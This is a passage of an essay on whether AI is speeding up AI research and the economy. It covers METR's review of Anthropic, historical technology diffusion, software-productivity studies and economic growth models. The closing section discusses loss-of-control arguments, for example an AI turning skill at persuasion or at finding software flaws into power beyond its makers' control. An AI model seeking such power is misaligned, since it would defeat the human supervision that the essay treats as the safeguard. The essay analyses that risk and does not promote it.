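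Anthropic's August statements are easier to reconcile with METR's estimate. The company said in its risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. METR's factor of two covers acceleration from all causes, and its guess about AI's share would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7, which is also less than two. METR was also describing October, when Anthropic had newer models than in August.

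AI agents look less impressive in OpenAI's records of its researchers' tasks. Naam reads these records as showing that AI's performance on real work is far behind benchmark trends. Unreliable agents can still save a lot of time as assistants, which is how METR found that people at Anthropic mostly use AI. Their unreliability would be a serious objection if they had to work unattended.

In March, agents at OpenAI finished 23% of tasks that take a researcher about three hours without any help from a person. By October, they finished 46%. If briefing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, a researcher who always let the agent try first, and did the task by hand when it failed, would have spent an average of about 2 hours 40 minutes on a three-hour task in March, a speed-up of 1.13. In October, the average would have been just under two hours, a speed-up of 1.54. Agents that fail more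 often than they succeed can therefore speed up work by roughly as much as METR attributes to AI. The calculation does not hold where checking takes as long as doing the work, or where nobody can tell that the agent has failed.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need much of this to estimate the returns to research effort and so judge whether the acceleration is likely to compound. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to say whether they depended on missing evidence, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

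METR says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, so access to all of it wouldn't settle every question. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to reconcile it. Publishing the evidence is more valuable for that reason, since other experts might interpret the same numbers differently. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

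Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but said revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap". The concern about a roadmap is plausible, because a list of the methods that worked best would help any competitor. It is a weaker reason to withhold summary figures, such as how fast algorithms had improved overall.

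In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions for its companion review, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

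The public statement wasn't false, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' assessment. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

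## How fast AI is spreading through the economy

Anthropic can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. Most organisations have to change much more before a new technology helps them much, and in the past those changes have taken decades. The electric motor is the example economists know best.

### Why factories took forty years

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that signs of the computer age were everywhere except in the productivity figures. The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, replied that electricity had gone through the same phase. In 1899, 18 years after Thomas Edison introduced central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity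 Growth* (David, 2000) and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) cover the rest of electricity's adoption curve.

| Year | Electric share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

A factory built for steam had heavy overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. At first, many owners kept this layout and used electric motors to turn sections of the shafting, each of which drove a group of machines. This "group drive" was easy to install but brought limited benefits, because it left the factory as it was. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. With no shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. One department could also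 stop for changes without shutting down the rest.

For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Over the next decade it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

The owners who waited had good reason to because, as David and Wright explain, the old plants still worked and scrapping them didn't pay. Electricity also got cheaper only slowly at first. Its real price fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by about 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The end of mass immigration from Europe mattered too. It left real industrial wages 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, as firms were adopting a system that used labour more efficiently.

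General-purpose technologies therefore don't always have to take forty years to spread. Tadepalli's estimate, given earlier, implies that the cost of getting a given score from an AI model falls by about 60% a year, so AI probably won't repeat the delay caused by expensive power. Firms are more likely to be slowed by old software, long contracts and job descriptions written for people, much as factories were slowed by old plant that still worked.

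Critics of the comparison have also said that computers spread much faster than motors, and the simplest measure supports them. Motors took 25 years to rise from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power, while computers took 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services firms get from their equipment. David prefers to count only the motors that drove individual tools and machines. Their share grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly the 26.4% he calculates for computers between 1979 and 1997. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the computer figures adjust for rising quality and the motor figures don't, and because David had several measures and periods to choose from.

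### The productivity J-curve

Rebuilding a business costs money before it pays off, and official statistics record the cost better than the result. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, but when staff spend a year redesigning how they work, the statistics include their wages and hours and omit the new procedures and skills that result. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics therefore understate productivity when a general-purpose technology is new and overstate it later.

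Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It adopts AI and assigns ten of them to reorganise the business for three years.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Goods produced | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 to 4 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year and rises by 33% in the fifth. Both figures are wrong because they exclude what the firm was building during the low-output years, when it made 30 fewer units of goods as a result. Output rose by 20% over the whole period, but part of that increase is the return on those 30 units. At 10% a year, the return accounts for three of the extra 20 units, so the true improvement is about 17%.

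Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate this hidden investment from share prices. If the market values a firm at far more than its recorded assets, they attribute part of the difference to procedures, training and other things that don't appear in the accounts. After correcting for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, they estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. The effect of AI was still small at that point. Their method assumes that investors value companies correctly, which is awkward for AI because a speculative bubble in AI shares would look just like a large stock of hidden capital.

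Brynjolfsson thinks the United States has passed the bottom of the curve. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes this. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by only 0.07% after economists at the San Francisco Fed removed the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder.

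A defender of the J-curve could accept the second figure and say that firms are still investing. The theory can explain fast productivity growth as the payoff from earlier investment and slow growth as a sign that the investment is still under way, so one year's figures can hardly count against it. The theory would be hard to defend if firms kept reorganising around AI for many years without productivity gains.

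### Trying AI, using it and depending on it

People who say that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology usually mean that many people have tried it. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it became widely available, and personal computers had reached the same share after three.

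Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how much people use each technology and how much a personal computer cost. Someone who spent thousands of dollars on a computer in 1984 probably meant to use it, whereas anybody can try a chatbot once for free. The objection about use is strong, since Bick and his co-authors estimated that AI was assisting with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The objection about cost partly supports the other side, since AI is cheap to try because it runs on devices people already own, and this advantage will last.

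Regular use is much rarer in some groups than in others. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, but a weekly user may ask it only one question. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that before GPT-5, even among paying subscribers, fewer than 7% used ChatGPT's "thinking" models on a given day. An Anthropic survey of academics found that 39% of economists had adopted coding agents, compared with 6% of researchers in public health and 4% in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them at least weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. The same tools are available to all of them, so most of the variation must come from their work and habits.

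The most representative figures on AI use by firms come from the US Census Bureau. Results in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would use it in under five years. Electric motors took about 15 years to go from 11% to half of factory power, but share of power is a much stricter measure than share of firms. A firm counts as an AI user if it uses AI in a single part of its business, which is like counting a factory as electric if it has one electric motor.

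Large companies have moved faster, but it isn't clear that they have profited. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These results are consistent with a J-curve, in which gains follow an initial dip, but also with agents that don't work very well.

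The laboratories' revenue suggests much deeper use, because customers rarely keep paying for something they have only tried. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion, up from the figure of just over $20 billion that its finance chief gave for 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives a similar figure for Anthropic at the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies have grown extraordinarily fast but together still take in only roughly a tenth of 1% of world output.

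### What happens between writing code and shipping it

Software companies are the furthest along, and some clearly depend on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that he wanted AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are packages of code changes developers submit for colleagues to check. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

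The company roughly met its target. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the output of coworkers in the same months. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave even smaller effects, one too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first adopted AI and kept rising as they used it more.

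The typical pull request got longer, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The extra pull requests were more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The company was an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limits on spending, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

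At this company, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This resembles the earlier pattern in manufacturing, where gains showed up mainly in new factories. However, the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference.

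Second, code review became the bottleneck. The company produced about three times as many pull requests but had only one and a half times as many people reviewing them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and more of their reviews were approvals without a comment. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but code that works now can still be hard to maintain later.

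Spending also grew far faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of the company's main coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If other customers are similar, the laboratories' revenue is a poor guide to how much more their customers produce.

Pull requests are also only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

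| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each step closer to the user. Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work at the later stages is the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. By the formula given earlier for researchers and chips, if the two inputs mattered equally at the start, unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only about 26% with human effort there unchanged.

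The number of releases may understate the benefit, because a developer can put more improvements into each one. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products had risen overall since mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Either the additional apps aren't much good, or people haven't found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the value.

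### Young workers

A firm can respond to AI without reorganising, by not replacing junior staff who leave, so effects on hiring might appear before effects on productivity. In an August 2026 update to their *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

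AI may be reducing the need for beginners by doing the simple tasks that firms used to give them, but there are other possible explanations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Companies that want to shrink usually start by hiring fewer young people, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in software. A change in American tax rules in 2022 also made programmers more expensive to employ. Managers may also be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do, in which case jobs would be disappearing before AI can do the work.

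Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare workers within the same firm, which controls for shocks that affect everyone at a company equally, but not for one that hits its software team hardest. The change in the gap over time is more helpful. Their original paper put the gap at 13%, and if the two figures are comparable, it has widened as the pandemic hiring boom has receded and AI has improved. That favours AI as a cause, though it doesn't distinguish the effect of AI itself from the effect of managers' expectations of it. A similar gap opening up among young accountants or paralegals, whose employers had no such boom, would be stronger evidence.

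### Can an AI company skip the queue?

None of this rules out an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or small businesses to adopt them. The doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic came when fewer than a quarter of American firms used AI. AI companies are also more like new factories than old ones, because most of their code is recent and their staff are already willing to use AI.

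Narayanan told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement wouldn't be an exception to the usual pattern of slow diffusion. His claim is about what happens after a laboratory has built a much better model, and it leaves open whether the laboratory can build one. Slow adoption outside the laboratories is therefore a reason to expect a delay between an intelligence explosion and its effects, but only weak evidence that no explosion is coming.

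His other argument, that AI must now learn from real workplaces, would count against the explosion itself. If it is right, models should improve quickly at programming, which laboratories do in-house, and much more slowly at work the laboratories can't observe, such as running a hospital ward. The argument would be refuted if models improved equally at both without access to the hospitals' records. Laboratories also need money for chips, so they can't ignore the rest of the economy forever. But with revenue growing this fast and investors willing to pay in advance, a shortage of customers is unlikely to stop them in the next two years.

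The studies of software firms offer a better normal-technology answer, because an AI company also writes software and has its own later stages of work. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, while its models improve about twice as fast. Demirer and colleagues found the same kind of pattern on GitHub, where the gain shrank after the code was written. If Anthropic's code output multiplies again next year and the pace of model improvement hardly changes, a shortage of people or experiments is limiting progress. If the pace rises nearly in step with code output, the later stages are becoming less of a limit.

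People who expect an explosion also reply that capable AI will make itself easier to adopt. Unlike a motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, an AI agent might read a company's manuals, connect to its old software, write any missing programs and teach the staff to use them. Something like this has happened on a small scale at the company He and colleagues studied, where within a year AI created a backlog of code to check and then took over much of the checking.

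Narayanan would probably respond that a tool is easiest to adopt when it changes least. On this view, an agent that fits into an existing job is the modern version of group drive, and the larger gains still require rebuilding the organisation. He gave O'Reilly the example of business software. If AI can write complex programs on request, it will make little sense for thousands of clients to adapt their work to one standard product, and developers will instead produce software for each team as it needs it. He expects that change to take decades and says its timing has little to do with how fast AI improves.

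His argument is stronger where the obstacle is permission, as in the hospitals discussed earlier, than where it is work such as moving 20 years of records from one system to another, which agents are getting better at. Competition could also get around some of the reluctance. New firms have no old plant to protect, and if they organised themselves around AI from the start, they could take customers from established firms that never adapted. However, although more newcomers are entering the app marketplaces, they are not yet winning more users, and in fields such as medicine and banking, a newcomer needs a licence.

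If adoption is getting easier, McKinsey's surveys should show the share of firms that see an effect on profit starting to rise from 37% along with the share that are expanding their use of agents. The gap between developers' gains in new and old code is a more direct test, because a firm's past decisions get in the way most in old code. He and colleagues couldn't tell which of the models released during their study had helped most, because the company's use of AI was rising steeply throughout. Repeating the study with models from late 2026 could show whether developers now gain as much in code from 2012 as in code from last year.

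## What could limit economic growth even with very capable AI

Even if every firm adopted AI without difficulty, the economy might not grow much faster. AI could write unlimited software, but building a house would still take land, electricity and people on site. Estimates of AI's effect range from adding less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth to raising total annual growth above 30%. They differ mostly because economists make different assumptions about how much work AI will take over.

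### Nordhaus's tests

Economists use "singularity" to mean economic growth whose yearly rate rises without limit. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) proposed looking for signs of one in national statistics. In a 2017 draft, he set the practical threshold at 20% growth a year.

His model has two inputs: labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and "information capital", meaning computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is above 1, firms shift their spending towards information capital as it gets cheaper. Because information capital also helps produce more of itself, growth keeps speeding up. If the elasticity is below 1, computers account for a shrinking share of costs as they get cheaper, and growth falls back to a rate determined by labour.

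Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, information capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. After about 70 years, its growth rate exceeds the range of his chart. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, yet by year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year, because total income grows much faster than workers' share of it shrinks.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* re-runs three of them with newer data and adds its own indicators. The table compares his results, from data up to about 2015, with the Lab's results of 1 July 2026.

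| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped, hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, could go either way |
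| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Yes, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped, hard to measure |

Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near, according to the published introduction reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024). His two positive results look so distant partly because he extended recent trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20% once that share reaches 80%, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus calls the projection primitive, and a linear trend is an odd basis for dating an acceleration. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objects that he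 used a small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model.

The Stanford researchers compare 12 indicators with the range they would expect from data up to 2019. In July they found strong evidence of a transformation in two, mild evidence in four and nothing unusual in six, and summed this up as "no decisive evidence".

The strong ratings in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker are weaker evidence than they seem. The tracker compares each indicator with its 2010 level, rather than the level its earlier trend implied, so that long-running trends count as evidence. Capital's share of income was rising long before ChatGPT, so it scores highly whether or not AI has had any effect. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth, which would have to rise in any growth explosion, look ordinary. Real interest rates have moved from neutral to mild evidence since an earlier edition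 of the tracker. Rates should rise if people expect to be much richer and so see less reason to save, but heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

### Weak links

The limit on a partly automated research project, described earlier, applies to production too. Suppose making a product takes ten hours of work, AI takes over nine of them, and nobody can speed up or automate the tenth. The same workforce can then make at most ten times as many products, and only if everyone switches to the remaining work. If that work requires a surgeon and the freed workers aren't surgeons, output may hardly rise.

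Economists call tasks complements when more of one is of little use without more of the others. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of AI and growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) summarise the result, which is that bottlenecks may limit how much automation raises growth, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

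Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide what the computer should calculate. In a working-paper version of the essay, he argues that growth will accelerate only once machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

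Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did unlimited amounts of a kind of work that now accounts for a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When s is one half, this equals the ceiling given earlier for researchers and chips.

| Work that AI makes unlimited | Share of the economy | Output multiple, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
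|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, where σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, such as extra diagnoses for missing nurses. At that value, they think unlimited cognitive labour would make the economy less than a fifth larger. Nordhaus found an elasticity of about 1, but this need not conflict with their figure because his is between labour and capital. Those are easier to swap than tasks are, since a firm can also give the same task to a machine instead of a person.

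The calculation leaves out what the freed workers do next. If they all moved to the remaining work and were as useful there as the people and equipment already doing it, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by nearly 80% at the same σ. Retraining takes time, for example when an accountant becomes an electrician, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the first few years.

An economy with weak links can still accelerate as machines take over more of them. Jones and Tonetti calculate that productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would have been at least 87% lower if firms had automated no more tasks after that year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, so most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines.

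These figures depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated and when. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to project two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks, in which case growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year. The fast scenario starts with growth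 of 4.2%, well above the actual American rate, so the economy isn't on that path yet.

Growth forecasts depend heavily on when automation comes. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because only the economists treat weak links as a serious constraint.

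### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. The published version, Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by those tasks' share of output multiplied by the average cost saving. The calculation has four steps:

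1. Tasks that AI could affect make up about 20% of the economy.
2. Within ten years, it will pay firms to use AI for about 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of output.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of such a task by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments behind the 27% covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. His adjusted figure is 0.53%. MIT Sloan puts his estimate for GDP at about 1% over the decade.

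The 4.6% estimate looks the most doubtful given the AI systems of 2026. Researchers judged which tasks AI could affect based on the language models of 2023, which couldn't carry out long jobs on a computer. The 23% figure comes from a study of when computer vision pays for itself, and the cost of running AI has fallen steeply since. The estimate of cost savings has held up better. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised developers' output by about 46%, so each code change took roughly 32% less of a developer's time, not far from Acemoglu's 27%.

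If AI were profitable to use in every task it could affect, the same cost saving would raise productivity by 2.9% over the decade. If it affected half the economy and cut costs by 30%, productivity would rise by 15%, or about 1.4 percentage points a year.

Published re-estimates are higher than Acemoglu's but still far from explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies his framework to a wider range of occupations and estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

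All such calculations depend on what the framework leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects most strongly to Acemoglu's dismissal of faster research. It argues that wider use of deep learning in science could by itself double productivity growth.

### When machines can replace nearly all labour

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI could do nearly all the work that people do. Today, a country that doubles its factories and offices without doubling its workforce gets less than twice the output. With such AI, companies could manufacture chips and robots to do the jobs people do now. The economy could then double its output by doubling all its main inputs. A larger AI workforce would also produce more new ideas, so output would more than double and growth would accelerate. Erdil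 and Besiroglu think growth could exceed 30% a year, about ten times the current world rate.

Whether growth gets that high depends on what the machines cost. Suppose an economy invests a share i of its output, its machines cost as much as they produce in v years, and a fraction d of them wears out each year. Growth is then i/v − d. Jones and Tonetti use 20%, 2.5 years and 5% for the present economy, which gives 3%. With the same investment and wear, growth reaches 30% only if a machine produces output worth its cost in about seven months. If the economy invested 40% of its output, the machine could take nearly 14 months. Better technology would make these payback times easier to achieve, while slow chip factories would make them harder.

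Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections and find most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they leave some open, including regulation. Governments could forbid AI to practise medicine or law, or restrict the construction of data centres and robot factories. A country that did this would give up a lot of growth, since an economy that grows by 30% a year is nearly 14 times as large after a decade, and rival countries might not impose the same limits. But governments have held back valuable technologies before, including nuclear power.

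Physical experiments also take time, and more AI researchers would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. This limits invention more than growth, because an economy with machine workers could expand for a long time by building more factories, solar panels and robots with existing designs.

Energy is a tighter constraint on that kind of expansion. If energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, it would double about every 2.6 years. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people use, so even at that pace it would take decades to reach that limit. Building mines, power stations and grids fast enough would be a problem much sooner. Nordhaus is optimistic about efficiency because the energy required for a calculation has fallen roughly ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer, but physical work such as lifting a steel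 beam can't improve by anywhere near that much.

After weighing the objections, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. They describe what would follow from AI that could replace nearly all labour, while Acemoglu forecasts a particular decade, so they could both be right. The ten-hour example shows how much of the gap between their conclusions comes from the share of work that AI takes over.

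| Share of working time that becomes free | Most that output can multiply |
|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 93% | 14 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | No ceiling |

AI can't cause explosive growth if it does only a small share of the work, however much it saves on that share. Acemoglu estimates the share at 4.6%. Even if AI did all of that work for free, output could rise by only about 5%, and with the cost savings he estimates, the gain falls to 0.66%. For output to grow 30% a year for ten years, AI would have to do about 93% of the work for free.

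### Current growth and economists' forecasts

Recent American figures don't settle which estimate is closer, because economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity. Technology companies are betting on a boom. The five largest in the United States spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale implies a possible boom in which the AI sector's productivity rises about 2.7-fold. A boom that size would justify the investment, but the companies could be wrong to expect it. It would also raise national output by much less than 2.7-fold, because AI is only one sector.

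For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute and co-authors from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale and Stanford asked five groups to forecast growth: academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

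The study also included a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the economists' forecasts for it.

| US indicator | 2025 | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
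| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

The economists were most uncertain about this scenario, and they made their forecasts before AI's mathematical successes of the autumn. But their caution can't come from doubts about AI's ability, because the scenario assumes it. Growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2% from 2030 would make the economy about a third larger by 2050. In the ten-hour example, AI would have the same effect if it freed about a quarter of working time, or somewhat more if some people left the labour force. The economists therefore seem to expect people to keep doing most of the work for two decades after AI becomes better at most of it. That could happen if firms adopt AI slowly or if the tasks AI can't do are very hard to staff. If AI removed those obstacles, the forecast would be far too low.

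## Whether greater ability brings power beyond human control

Economists who model AI and growth usually assume that people own the machines and decide what they do. Many definitions of the singularity instead assume that people lose control of what happens next. I. J. Good thought people could keep control of an ultraintelligent machine if it was docile enough to tell them how. Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can keep control of AI far more advanced than today's without relying on it to be docile.

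### Ability, power and people with tools

Arguments that people will lose control of AI usually hold that greater ability will bring it greater power, and that with enough power it will escape its makers' control. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* reproduces a figure in which Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that ability leads to power. Ability is what a system could do given the chance, while power is what it can actually change in the world. An AI that could run a national electricity grid perfectly has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for safety in the rules and institutions that determine who uses AI, for what, and under which constraints.

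Ability is different from power, but it is a means of getting power. An AI that is good at finding software flaws or persuading people may not need anyone to connect it to other systems. Intelligence clearly isn't enough by itself, since heads of government are rarely the cleverest people in their countries, but they hire clever people because intelligence helps. How much safety the distinction offers depends on how easily a system can turn ability into power.

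Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool, so they compare it with people who use it, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people. On this view, each improvement in AI also makes its supervisors more capable. Chess fits this view poorly, since a human player now adds nothing to a computer's play, though for a while a good player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone.

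Supervising an AI is easier than outperforming it, because a supervisor only has to notice when something has gone wrong and be able to stop it. Supervision works best where checking is easy. A mathematician can trust a formal proof without understanding all of it if a computer has checked every step, but no comparable check exists for a business plan or a military strategy.

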